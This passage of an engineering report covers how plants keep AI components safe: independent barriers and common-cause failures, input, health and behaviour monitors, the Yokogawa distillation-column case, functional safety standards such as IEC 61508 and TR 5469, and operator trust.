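Tests can show that an AI component fails in fewer than one in ten or one in a hundred demands, but many safety functions must fail much less often than that. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC therefore expect the equipment around the AI to provide much of the safety. They suggest combining the AI with "the simplest possible technology", because engineers can list nearly all the ways a simple device can fail. On the chemical vessel, the simple device might be a trip that closes the feed valve at 90 °C, whatever the AI is doing.

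A barrier is anything that can stop an AI error from causing harm, such as a device, a program or a person. The chance of harm is

chance that the AI errs × chance that the barrier fails when the AI has erred

Suppose an AI component controls the vessel's cooling and makes one dangerous error a year. If the trip fails once in 1,000 demands, a runaway happens about once in 1,000 years. The AI's error rate still matters, because with the same trip, an AI that made a dangerous error every day would cause a runaway about once every 2.7 years.

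### Shared causes

The second factor in the formula is the barrier's failure rate in the situations where the AI has gone wrong, which can be far higher than its average failure rate.

Suppose one in ten of the AI's dangerous errors happens because the temperature sensor reads too low. If the trip uses the same sensor, it fails every time this happens. The number of runaways per year is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.101

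This is about one every ten years instead of one every 1,000 years. Routine tests could easily miss the problem. If a technician sends the trip an artificial signal of 95 °C, the test bypasses the sensor, so the trip closes the valve as it should.

Shared training data can also make an AI and its check fail together. Suppose one model inspects welds, a second checks its answers, and each misses 10 per cent of defects. If their errors are independent, both miss the same defect only 1 per cent of the time. But suppose half of the first model's misses are a type of defect that was absent from its training films. A second model trained on the same films will probably miss those too, in which case the pair misses at least 5 per cent of defects. Engineers therefore have to trace what the AI and the barrier have in common, including sensors, training data, computers, power supplies and the people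 who calibrate the instruments.

### Limits, isolation and back-ups

Adelard describes several ways to limit an AI component's output. Developers can build the component to produce only values in a certain range, or conventional software can cap the output before it reaches the plant. A physical stop can also keep a cooling valve at least 30 per cent open, and it still works if the computer fails, when a software cap may not.

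A limit on the valve's position does not stop an overreacting model from swinging the valve between 30 and 100 per cent until it wears out. Engineers would need a separate limit on how fast the valve may move.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC also suggest limits on inputs. For example, if a broken sensor reports 900 °C, a conventional program can reject the reading before the model uses it.

Isolation means that the AI has no way to affect a safety function. An AI program that looks for trends in recorded data could receive the data over a one-way link, which also makes an attack harder. However, Adelard points out that an operator interprets the program's output. If the operator changes a trip setting because of what the program found, the AI has indirectly affected a safety function.

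A conventional back-up can rarely take over the AI's whole task, so when a monitor detects a problem, the system usually has to move to a safe state or hand control to a person. Neither is simple, because a nuclear reactor, for example, still needs cooling after shutdown, and a person needs time to work out what has happened. Sometimes a crude back-up is enough. For example, a controller that fully opens the cooling valve would waste water and might spoil the batch, but it would keep the vessel cool.

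The regulators also see advantages in building an AI system from small modules, each with a defined task. In the British weld proposal, one component finds defects and another decides which of them need action. If the system starts to miss serious defects, engineers can test the two components separately to find the cause. A single large model would give them only the final answer. Engineers must still test the whole modular system, because a change to the first component also changes what the second one receives.

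### Where the AI may operate

To decide when a barrier should activate, engineers need to know the conditions in which the plant is safe and those in which the AI works. Adelard distinguishes three regions, shown here with invented figures for the vessel.

| Region | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe region | The system remains safe | Up to 95 °C |
| Effective region | The supplier's specifications and tests show that the AI works | 55 to 80 °C |
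| Operating envelope | The plant expects to use the AI here | 60 to 75 °C |

The operating envelope should lie inside both the region where the vessel is safe and the region where the AI has been shown to work. If the vessel reaches 78 °C, it has left the envelope, but the AI still works and may bring the temperature down by itself. At 85 °C the vessel is still safe, but nobody has shown that the AI works there, so a monitor should already have handed control to something else.

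The trip has to act before the vessel reaches 95 °C. Suppose the vessel warms by 2 °C a minute without cooling, and the sensor and feed valve together take two minutes to respond. The temperature then rises another 4 °C after passing the trip setting. With a setting of 90 °C, it peaks at about 94 °C, provided the reaction slows as soon as the feed stops.

Real regions are harder to draw, because they depend on pressure, flow and composition as well as temperature. Adelard warns that performance is not guaranteed even inside the effective region, so an AI that works at 69 and 71 °C might still fail at 70 °C with an unusual flow.

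### Three kinds of monitor

An environment monitor checks whether the AI's inputs are within its operating conditions. This is easy for a single temperature but harder for combinations of readings. For example, if a vessel's pressure normally rises with its temperature, a high temperature with a low pressure is outside those conditions, even though each reading is within its usual range.

Images are much harder to check. A specification might say that a camera needs "good lighting", but Adelard notes that no simple rule can determine whether a given picture meets that condition. It may be more practical to change the surroundings, for example by installing lamps and a light meter. The operator could also restrict the AI to inputs very similar to those already tested, but this would remove much of its benefit, since a trained model is meant to handle new cases.

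Researchers are developing detectors that recognise unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with the training data. A detector might measure how much a new radiograph differs from the most similar one in the training data. But a slightly darker radiograph differs in every pixel and may be harmless, while a new type of crack may change only a few pixels. The detector therefore has to learn which differences matter, using the same data as the model. It works properly only if those data represent the inputs it will receive in the plant, and this is uncertain.

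Such a detector is also difficult to test. Developers can try it on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of, such as upside-down films or films of another metal, but not on those nobody has foreseen. In some cases, adding a detector also makes the model's ordinary answers less accurate. Adelard concludes that monitors "should not be heavily relied upon" for this purpose. It recommends making the model more robust and using the hazard analysis to find out what would happen if an unfamiliar input got through.

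A health monitor checks the AI component itself for signs of uncertainty. It may use a confidence score, or change the input slightly and see whether the answer stays the same. For example, it could brighten a radiograph a little and run the model again. If the answer changes from "pore" to "no defect", a radiographer should look at the film.

This monitor catches inconsistent errors but misses consistent ones. A model that was not trained on a certain defect may miss it at every brightness. If 60 of the model's 100 errors are consistent, the monitor misses all 60, however few false alarms it gives. Since the monitor depends on the model's calculations, the dutyholder can seldom claim that the two are independent.

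A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs. It can reject an impossible value or keep a controller within its operating envelope, but it is less useful where a wrong answer looks like a right one. For example, "no defect" is a normal result for a weld, so a monitor that receives only this result cannot detect a missed defect.

Behaviour monitors work best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. If an AI component proposes fuel arrangements for a reactor, conventional physics programs can calculate whether each one is safe. The AI can then be wrong 99 times in 100, as long as the programs reliably reject the unsafe ones. Engineers can also test a planned sequence of valve movements on a digital twin, a computer model that reproduces the current state of the plant. But if developers trained the AI on the same model, any mistake in that model affects both the plan and the check.

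### What an ordinary control system may claim

Limits and monitors are often programs in the plant's ordinary control system, which restricts what a safety case can claim for them. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, an operator may claim that a protective function in an ordinary control system reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. The operator must also assume that the control system itself causes a dangerous failure at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

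If a fault in the control system starts the accident, the operator may count at most one protective function in that system against it, and only if that function is separate enough from the part that failed. An output cap that runs on the same controller as the AI might therefore not count in the calculation when the controller fails.

These limits apply however good the AI is. Suppose the control system causes one dangerous failure every 11 years, and a separate function within that system stops nine out of ten of them, leaving one every 110 years. To reach one every 10,000 years, the plant must cut the rate by a further factor of about 90 using something outside the control system, such as a relief valve or a separate safety system at SIL 1 or 2. One failure every 11 years is the lowest rate the operator may assume for the control system, and a higher rate would be more appropriate without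 good evidence about the AI.

### Sludge: three measurements with one cause

The AI component in the British sludge proposal traces the outline of a falling drop in video images. According to ONR, established algorithms then calculate the sludge's strength from how the drop deforms, and a qualified person decides how far to fill the container.

The target of two correct drops in every three relies on repeated measurement to guard against single errors. The system could take the middle of the three estimates. If one estimate is very wrong, the middle value still lies within the range of the two correct ones. If two estimates are wrong, but one is too high and the other too low, the middle value is the correct one.

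With the accuracy of 80 per cent per drop assumed earlier, the system meets this target 89.6 per cent of the time if its errors are independent. Now suppose that half of the errors have a common cause, such as glare on the camera, which makes all the drops in a set wrong. This happens in 10 per cent of sets. In the remaining sets, the accuracy per drop must be 8/9 to give the same 80 per cent overall, so the chance of a correct majority is

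0.9 × [(8/9)³ + 3 × (8/9)² × (1/9)] = 86.9%

| Share of errors with a common cause | At least 2 of 3 drops right | At least 3 of 5 drops right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| Half | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| All | 80.0% | 80.0% |

If half the errors have a common cause, the result cannot exceed 90 per cent, however many drops the system films. Glare would also tend to push all the estimates in the same direction, so taking the middle value would not help. A second camera at a different angle would reduce this problem. Occasionally measuring the sludge's strength directly would be better still, because that does not depend on a camera.

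### Waste sorting: the items nobody checks

The gamma detector in the waste-sorting proposal checks only the items the AI component picks out. The second factor in the formula is therefore 1 for any item the AI misses, unless the operator adds another check.

The effect of a missed item depends on where the remaining waste goes. The sites want to separate intermediate-level waste from low-level waste, which has less strict disposal requirements. Suppose the AI detects intermediate-level items and everything else goes to low-level disposal. With a detection rate of 80 per cent, 20 out of 100 intermediate-level items would wrongly go to low-level disposal.

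The operator could reverse the arrangement, so that the AI looks for low-level items and everything else goes to intermediate-level storage. The gamma detector would then check every item on its way to the less strict route. If the AI missed 20 out of 100 low-level items, those items would take up expensive storage space but would not endanger anyone. A gamma measurement of the remaining waste would protect against misses in either arrangement, but it might slow the sorting, and speed is the main reason for using AI here.

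A camera and a gamma detector share few weaknesses, so their errors are more likely to be independent than those of two cameras. A metal sheet on top of an item could still affect both, by hiding the item from the camera and blocking some of its radiation.

The present process's clean record is stronger evidence the more items it covers. After 3,000 items without an error, the operator could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 goes wrong. The AI system would need evidence at least as strong before anyone could call it equally safe.

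### Yokogawa's control of a distillation column

An AI component has operated two valves on a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, since 2022. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. To save steam, the plant heats the column partly with waste heat from other processes, but the supply varies, and rain or snow can suddenly cool the column. Before the AI was introduced, operators adjusted the valves by hand because attempts at conventional automatic control had failed. Nearly all public information about the project comes from Yokogawa, which supplied the AI, and from its customer.

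The model learned through reinforcement learning on a plant simulator. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president, reports about 30 learning trials. The companies then ran the model on past plant data, including data from periods with problems, and on live data (Yokogawa, 2022). Experienced operators also judged its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story, adds that operators at first typed the model's valve settings into the control system themselves. The AI took direct control only after these steps, for 35 days in January and February 2022.

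The plant kept safeguards outside the AI, including interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions are met, and its emergency shutdown and fire protection systems. The companies also had a plan for AI malfunctions. The plant's staff said they could simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation meant manual control, so the fallback depended on operators who still knew how to control them by hand.

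During the trial, operators called a manager several times to ask if they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. As far as anyone has reported, the AI was right. But an operator who asks permission first is a slower barrier than an automatic trip, and a safety case should allow for the delay.

The companies announced the AI's formal adoption in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the AI used 40 per cent less steam than manual control to maintain the liquid level, and that no problems occurred although the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C over the year. According to the customer story, the AI is still in routine use and keeps the level within about 5 per cent of its target.

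It is unclear whether the model changed after the 35-day trial. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but the customer story says a new version began work in April 2022. If the model did change, the trial and the following year are evidence about two different versions.

The record supports much less than the "100%" reliability that plant staff report for the model. With 95 per cent confidence, 840 hours without a dangerous error show only that such errors happen less often than about once every 12 days. A full year without one would show that there are fewer than about three a year. If there were three a year and the emergency shutdown failed once in 1,000 demands, an accident would happen about once in 330 years. The record is good evidence that the AI controls the column well, but the case for safety still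 rests on the interlocks and the emergency shutdown. Yokogawa's accounts omit how often these acted and how often operators stopped the AI, which would be the most useful figures for another plant.

The technology has since moved to a larger site, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents now control the removal of acidic gases from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) says that it introduced the agents in three phases and connected them to the plant's control system to use existing safety functions. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

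Yokogawa made AI functions a standard part of its main control system on 19 November 2026, according to its announcement, *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents without human review, reports that the AI now runs inside the same controller as the ordinary control loops. If that is correct, one controller fault could disable both the AI and the conventional control that would replace it. This would make it even more important for the emergency shutdown to have its own controller and sensors.

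### Objections to relying on barriers

Tight limits can remove the benefit of using AI. The operators in Yokkaichi said the AI sometimes made valve movements no human would think of. Limiting it to the movements operators usually made would have prevented some of the behaviour that may have made it better. Adelard accepts that a narrow range of outputs is easier to monitor but leaves less room for improvement. Engineers can reduce this conflict by basing the limits on the hazard analysis instead of on what operators usually do. Operators may have used only part of the safe region because it was easier to manage by hand.

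Sometimes the conflict remains, as in the sludge proposal. The operator could set a maximum filling level that is safe even for the runniest sludge. An AI error could then never cause an overfilled container, but the AI could also never recommend filling one above that level. Any saving from fuller containers requires some trust in the AI's estimate or another way to measure the sludge.

Safe outputs alone do not justify using AI, because the ALARP test also requires a comparison with the alternatives. The Yokkaichi plant has part of that comparison, since it had tried conventional control and measured the steam used under manual control. But saving steam does not reduce the risk of an accident. Yokogawa also claims that the AI prevents human error. For a British safety case, the operator would need figures for the errors avoided and for any new ones.

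Barriers can also cause harm through spurious trips, which stop a plant that was running safely. Each stop places demands on other equipment, and restarting the plant has its own risks. A monitor that checks the AI once a minute makes about 525,000 checks a year. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the monitor stops the plant about five times a year.

The operator can compare this risk with the benefit. In the vessel example, an AI that makes one dangerous error a year, backed by a good trip, leads to ten runaways in 10,000 years. A monitor that independently catches 90 per cent of the errors prevents nine of these runaways. If one restart in 10,000 causes an equally serious accident, five extra stops a year from false alarms add five accidents over the same period. The monitor is still worth having, but if false alarms doubled, it would do more harm than good. The harm would be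 smaller if the monitor switched to conventional control instead of stopping the plant, or if it acted only when two out of three independent sensors agreed.

### Starting strict and relaxing later

Operators know least about an AI system when they first use it, which is why ONR favours extra controls early on. It wants dutyholders to plan from the start for relaxing those controls later. For example, a waste-sorting line might need space for an extra gamma detector that the operator could later remove or use only for samples.

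The formula shows how much evidence each relaxation needs. Suppose a gamma measurement of the remaining waste catches nine out of ten items that the AI has missed. Without this measurement, ten times as many items go to the wrong place. To keep the risk the same, the operator would have to show, before removing the measurement, that the AI misses only a tenth as many items as the safety case originally assumed, which takes about ten times as many tests.

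To judge whether the AI would be safe without the extra detector, the operator also needs to record every item the detector catches. While the detector is in use, hardly any waste goes to the wrong place, even if the AI performs badly, so a clean record shows only that the whole system works.

If the operator removes the extra detector completely, its information about the AI's errors is lost too. The AI's misses may go unnoticed, and nobody will know if they become more frequent. It is safer to keep measuring a random sample and to decide in advance which results would require a return to the full check. A new version of the model should also require it.

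Commercial pressure may make controls easier to remove than to restore. Months without problems can also give false reassurance, because they may not include the conditions in which the AI fails. The first trial in Yokkaichi, for example, took place entirely in winter, and only the longer test covered a summer.

Staged relaxation is therefore best suited to checks that find errors often enough for the operator to count them, and does not suit the last barriers against a severe accident. If the vessel's trip fails once in 1,000 demands, removing it would make a runaway 1,000 times as frequent. To compensate, the operator would have to show that the AI makes a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 years instead of once a year. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 years of operation without a dangerous error.

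## What standards contribute to trust

The conventional devices that protect a plant from AI errors must be reliable. To judge whether a safety relay is reliable, a chemical company checks that the manufacturer followed a standard, a document in which experts have agreed how to specify, build or test something. The company then doesn't have to test the relay thousands of times itself. If the relay conforms to the standard, the company can believe that the manufacturer did what the document requires. This is a good reason to trust the relay only if meeting those requirements makes relays reliable, and the link between meeting a standard and being reliable is much less certain for AI.

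Conformity can also have legal effects. Under the EU AI Act, a system that conforms to certain European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. This presumption makes compliance easier to prove, but it adds no evidence that the system works.

### Four kinds of document

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general standard for it, and manufacturers apply it to products such as sensors and shutdown computers. Chemical and oil companies use a related standard, IEC 61511, when they combine these products into a safety system. Conformity shows that engineers assigned each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) and followed the design and testing rules for that level.

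Nuclear plants have their own software standards. IEC 60880 covers programs for the most important safety functions, such as shutting down the reactor, and IEC 62138 covers programs for less important safety functions. IEEE 7-4.3.2 is an American standard for computers in reactor safety systems. Conformity to these standards shows that developers followed strict rules for writing and checking the program, including rules for the software tools they used.

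ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard from 2023, requires an organisation to set a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and audit its own work. Auditors certify the organisation and not its products, so a certified supplier could still sell a weld-inspection model that misses half of all defects. The certificate is more useful for judging whether the supplier is likely to keep proper records of its model versions.

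The most detailed guidance on AI in safety functions is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), usually called TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. TR 5469 is a technical report, which contains information but no requirements, so a supplier can use it but cannot conform to it.

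People disagree about whether the older standards allow AI at all. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads IEC 61508 as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above, and adds that IEC 60880 bans it from nuclear software at high integrity levels. But the entry in IEC 61508 is for "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", one of its listed software design techniques, rather than for AI in general. "Not recommended" also still allows developers to use the technique if they justify it to the assessor. *AI at work* (2021) is more accurate in finding that IEC 61508 does not consider the specifics of AI.

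The entry still matters because the reasons for it also apply to trained models. AI can make software harder to understand, predict and test, and an assessor would probably raise these objections to any trained model in a safety function. According to TR 5469, the entry is under review for future editions.

### From requirement to code

Conventional standards build confidence by making every requirement traceable. Suppose the hazard analysis of the chemical vessel requires the feed valve to close when the temperature passes 90 °C. Engineers number this requirement and assign it to one part of the program. A programmer writes the line that compares the temperature with 90 °C, and a tester checks it around that limit. A reviewer can follow the number from the hazard analysis to the test and confirm that nobody forgot the requirement.

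The reviewer can also trace each line of code back to a requirement. If a line disables the trip during maintenance and no requirement covers this, the programmer has to explain the line or remove it.

For a weld inspection model, a reviewer can trace the hazard analysis to a requirement such as "find lack of fusion", and that requirement to a set of labelled radiographs, but no further. TR 5469 explains that the choice of training data replaces the written specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. No single value in the model represents lack of fusion, and a reviewer cannot trace any value back to a requirement.

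Some software checks can become meaningless when applied to neural networks. IEC 61508 includes "statement coverage", the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. In a conventional program, 100 per cent coverage means that the tests have run even the rarely used lines. A neural network usually has hardly any branches, because it performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. Testing it on a single radiograph could therefore run practically every line, and the developers could truthfully report full coverage after one test.

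TR 5469 assesses which techniques in IEC 61508 still work for AI. Many do, including fault trees, statistical testing and analysing the impact of a change. Others, such as coding rules, suit the software libraries that run the model but are very difficult to apply to the model itself.

Developers can repair part of the chain by tracing hazards to data. TR 5469 suggests four checks, shown here for the weld model:

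- Every hazard has data, so there are test films that show lack of fusion.
- The films cover the reasonable variations, such as different steel thicknesses and beam angles.
- There are enough films, and they are diverse enough.
- The answers stay the same when a film changes in ways that should not matter, such as a slight rotation.

These checks can show that the right examples were available, but, as TR 5469 acknowledges, they do not guarantee that the model learned the right behaviour from them.

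### How TR 5469 classifies AI

TR 5469 covers three ways of using AI. An AI component can carry out part of a safety function, for example by recognising a gas flame on camera and triggering a shutdown. Conventional safety equipment can protect a plant that AI controls, as the interlocks do on the distillation column in Yokkaichi. Engineers can also use AI to develop a safety function, for example to write a shutdown program.

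It then proposes six usage levels based on how closely the AI is connected to the safety function. The table adds examples from industrial plants.

| Level | Role of the AI | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works in a safety system and can make decisions automatically | Flame detector that shuts off the gas |
| A2 | Works in a safety system but cannot make its decisions | Program that reports a possible sensor fault in the shutdown system |
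| B1 | Helps only to develop a function that can make decisions automatically | Tool that writes the code for a trip |
| B2 | Helps only to develop a function that cannot make decisions automatically | Tool that writes the code for a diagnostic display |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Advice on turbine maintenance |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it | Forecast of product quality on an isolated computer |

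AI technology also falls into three classes. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review using existing functional safety standards, such as a simple formula whose values an engineer has set by hand. For class II, the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra methods that fill the gaps. For class III, engineers cannot identify such methods. One AI component can contain elements of several classes. For example, the libraries that run a neural network may be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

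The level and the class together determine what developers should do. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, and the model may keep learning during operation. At all other levels, the model must stay fixed after training. At these levels, class I needs only existing standards, while class II needs additional requirements. According to TR 5469, no known methods would reduce the risk sufficiently for class III.

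The boundary between classes II and III is a matter of judgement. TR 5469 gives the example of a neural network that analyses camera images in a car, which it puts in class II because methods are available for each property the network should have. To make the labels reliable, for instance, two people label every image independently and a third labels a random 10 per cent. The example does not show that these methods are good enough. A supplier could put a model in class II because a method exists for every property, while an assessor who finds the methods weak could put the same model in class III.

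### A hydrogen leak in the scheme

The choice of level can be just as debatable. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an AI system that predicts how hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation better. A separate emergency shutdown system with conventional logic performs the safety function. The designers therefore put the AI at level D, which allows them to use any class of model and update it during operation.

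Level C may fit better. Suppose hydrogen leaks once a year, and operators with good AI predictions stop nine leaks in ten before the shutdown system has to act. The system then has to act once in ten years. If it fails once in 1,000 demands, a leak continues unchecked once in 10,000 years. If the predictions become misleading and operators stop only half of the leaks, the system has to act every two years, and a leak continues unchecked once in 2,000 years. As with the turbine advice, the AI has changed how often the plant's protection has to act, and TR 5469 gives this kind of effect as an example of level C.

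The designers could defend level D by giving the operators no credit in the safety case. Every leak would then count as a demand on the shutdown system, and the designers would claim one unchecked leak in 1,000 years, however bad the predictions were. They would also have to prevent the operators from overriding the shutdown on the basis of an AI prediction. If the designers want credit for the operators' better response, they have to accept level C, with a fixed model and more evidence about it.

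### The planned successor

ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the technical report TR 5469. Unlike a report, a specification can contain requirements. The *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body, describes a joint working group of specialists in AI and functional safety. Part 2 of the specification is to contain guidance, including on how security threats can affect safety.

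ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* entered the work programme in May 2024. According to the German standards body DIN, it is intended to set requirements on processes, methods, techniques and system architectures for the same three uses of AI as in TR 5469. Developers would apply them together with existing functional safety standards, so a shutdown system containing AI would still have to meet IEC 61508 or IEC 61511.

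ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (TS 22440-3), which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A draft at this stage can still change considerably. If a supplier already advertises conformity with TS 22440, a buyer should be wary and ask which draft the supplier used.

### Methods for building the argument

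The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) guides developers through a safety case for a trained model. ONR used it in the sandbox as an example from other industries. It has six steps, which would look roughly like this for the weld model:

1. The developers define the scope. From the hazard analysis of the whole inspection, they take the part that the model has to fulfil, such as finding 95 per cent of serious defects, and describe the films it will receive.
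2. They turn this into requirements that someone can test, such as finding 95 per cent of pores at least 1 millimetre deep at every exposure the plant uses.
3. They specify and collect the data, divide them into separate sets for training and testing, and justify any gaps.
4. They train the model, record why they chose this type of model, and check it on internal test data.
5. Other people verify the model against each requirement, using data that the developers have not seen.
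6. The developers connect the model to the scanner and the rest of the system, test it there, and plan how the system will handle the model's errors.

Each of the six AMLAS steps produces evidence and comes with an outline of the argument that the evidence supports. If verification shows that the model misses pores in thick steel, the developers go back to the data or the training. AMLAS does not determine how many films are enough. It relies on the hazard analysis that the developers start from, so an error there carries through every step.

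The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, has organised its guidance on AI in functional safety around ten "pillars". The guidance stresses hazard analysis, specification, system architecture, the choice of data, and verification. According to ONR, the pillars highlight the risks of using AI in safety systems, and the guidance draws heavily on IEC 61508. An engineer who knows that standard will therefore recognise most of the process and can concentrate on what AI changes.

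The IEC's report on AI in nuclear facilities, TR 63468 (2023), surveys possible applications in instrumentation, control and electrical systems and considers where standards would be useful. As a technical report, it contains no requirements.

In 2023, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and offshore installations, published DNV-RP-0671, a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems. It treats assurance as a set of claims about the whole system, each with its own evidence, much like a British safety case. This makes it a natural starting point for an oil or gas company, but following it does not replace a regulator's acceptance.

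### An AI aid in a reactor control room

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. No standard specifically covers such a system. The regulators would expect the dutyholder to find the closest standards, identify what they don't cover because the system uses AI, and choose a mitigation for each gap.

Suppose the aid reads the plant's instruments during a disturbance, names the likely cause and suggests which written procedure the operators should follow. The regulators list relevant standards but leave the analysis to the dutyholder. Part of it might look like this:

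| Standard or guidance | What it covers | Gap | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61226 | How important each function is for safety | Advice may rank low although operators act on it | Rank the aid by the worst action that wrong advice could cause |
| IEC 61839 | Which tasks go to people and which to machines | The aid may be good at common disturbances and bad at rare ones | Restrict it to disturbances on which it has passed tests |
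| IEC 62138 | Software for less important safety functions | Nobody can trace requirements into the trained model | Apply the standard to the surrounding program, and add a conventional check of each suggestion |
| IEC 61772 and NUREG-0700 | Screens and other displays | A wrong suggestion can look as clear as a right one | Show the readings that support and contradict it |
| IEC 61771 | Verification and validation of the control room design | Retraining changes the aid afterwards | Repeat the simulator trials for every new version |

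If the dutyholder ranks the aid among the most important safety functions, the stricter IEC 60880 applies instead of IEC 62138. TR 5469 is of limited help here because it mainly concerns protective devices and offers no method for AI that reduces risk by informing users.

A conventional check on the AI aid's suggestions is especially useful because existing standards fully apply to it. Each emergency procedure has entry conditions, such as low pressure in the cooling circuit. A short program can compare these conditions with instrument readings and block any suggested procedure whose conditions are not met. If the aid is wrong in five disturbances out of 100 and the program blocks four of those suggestions, one wrong suggestion per 100 disturbances reaches the operators.

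That remaining error is also the hardest to notice, because the wrong procedure fits the readings the program checks. For example, a leak from a main cooling pipe and a leak from a steam generator tube both lower the pressure, but they need different responses. The dutyholder could add checks that distinguish them, such as one for radioactivity in the steam. With enough such checks, however, the program might be able to choose the procedure itself, and the plant would no longer need the AI.

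Some gaps may have no adequate mitigation. The regulators consider the use of AI very hard to justify where a failure would have very serious consequences. They also say that in some applications conventional equipment cannot effectively prevent the harm.

### Does conformity justify trust?

Someone who trusts an AI system because it conforms to a standard has to assume that the requirements are sufficient for safety, that they suit this use, and that an assessor can tell whether the developers have met them.

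Even for conventional software, it is uncertain whether the requirements are sufficient, because experts can only judge how far careful development reduces the failure rate. But they can base that judgement on decades of experience with programs written this way. For AI in the nuclear sector, the UK's ONR wrote in April 2026 that good practice is emerging and "is yet to be validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny". In 2024, CNSC, ONR and US NRC had concluded that standards for nuclear AI did not provide sufficient assurance where the consequences of failure are high, and that consensus standards were unlikely to be available in the near future. The assumption that the requirements are sufficient is the weakest of the three, and more careful auditing cannot strengthen it, because an auditor checks only whether the developers followed the requirements.

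Whether the requirements suit the use depends on the plant. Two of the worked examples in TR 5469 are a car and a warehouse robot. Both can usually stop when the AI's output is uncertain, but a reactor still needs cooling after shutdown. A dutyholder who borrows a method from another industry therefore has to check whether the method relies on a safe state that the plant lacks.

Assessors also have difficulty when requirements are vague. Any two assessors of the temperature trip would test it just below and just above 90 °C. But if test data must be, in the words of TR 5469, "sufficiently large and sufficiently diverse", one assessor might accept 300 films and another might demand 3,000, so the same model could pass with one and fail with the other.

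Supporters of standards can reply that agreed methods make evidence comparable, which is useful even before anyone has shown that the methods are sufficient. Suppose one supplier reports that its weld model is 98 per cent accurate, and another that its model finds 91 per cent of pores above 1 millimetre. A buyer cannot tell from these figures which model is better. If both suppliers had followed AMLAS, each would have had to state the requirement, where the films came from and who ran the final test. Omissions would also be easier to spot. In the British weld proposal, for example, a requirement on false alarms would have had no evidence beside it, because the developers had not tested the model on sound welds.

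This is a good argument for using the methods, but it is not enough to justify trust. Conformity would show that the developers had addressed certain questions, but the buyer would still have to judge the answers. Comparable evidence can also share a flaw. If a method omits a hazard, every supplier who follows it may omit it too, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Evidence for different AI applications is still of limited comparability, and ONR expects that, in the near term, each application will probably need its own framework for evidence. Common methods would let the industry learn faster, because a failure at one plant would reveal a weakness in tests that other plants also rely on. Conventional standards improved in this way over several decades. Improving AI standards this way would require plants to report their models' errors, including those that a barrier caught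 before they did harm.

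## Operators' trust, competence and training

Many of the barriers against AI errors are people. A radiographer reads the flagged films, an engineer approves the maintenance plan, and the operators in Yokkaichi can stop the AI. These barriers work only if people rely on the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

Operators have calibrated trust in a system when they rely on it as much as its reliability in the case at hand warrants. If a model that checks weld radiographs errs on 0.1 per cent of ordinary films and 5 per cent of films of repaired welds, a radiographer with calibrated trust examines the films of repairs much more closely. A radiographer who knows only the average error rate would give both kinds the same attention, which is too little for the repairs.

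Trust is a user's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system. Adelard separates a person's general readiness to trust AI, which depends on things like personality and experience, from their impression of a particular system. Either can be high even when the system is poor.

Acceptance, the willingness to use a system, is also a separate concept. If an aid makes 100 suggestions, of which 95 are right, one operator might accept them all while another rejects ten, including four of the five wrong ones. A supplier who measured only acceptance would prefer the first operator, even though the second lets through one error instead of five. The second operator also rejects six good suggestions.

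### Why operators can trust a gauge

According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, reactor operators learn to trust their instruments because the instruments are reliable and predictable, and because odd readings are usually easy to notice. Operators can memorise the logic circuits and do channel checks, which compare several instruments that measure the same quantity. If three pressure gauges show 70 bar and a fourth shows 55, the fourth is probably faulty.

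Gauges can still mislead operators who do not make such comparisons. At BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, operators were pumping liquid into a distillation tower while almost none flowed out. A badly calibrated instrument showed the level slowly falling, although the tower was overfilling. Comparing the flows in and out would have exposed the error, but they appeared on separate screens. The liquid overflowed and its vapour exploded, killing 15 people.

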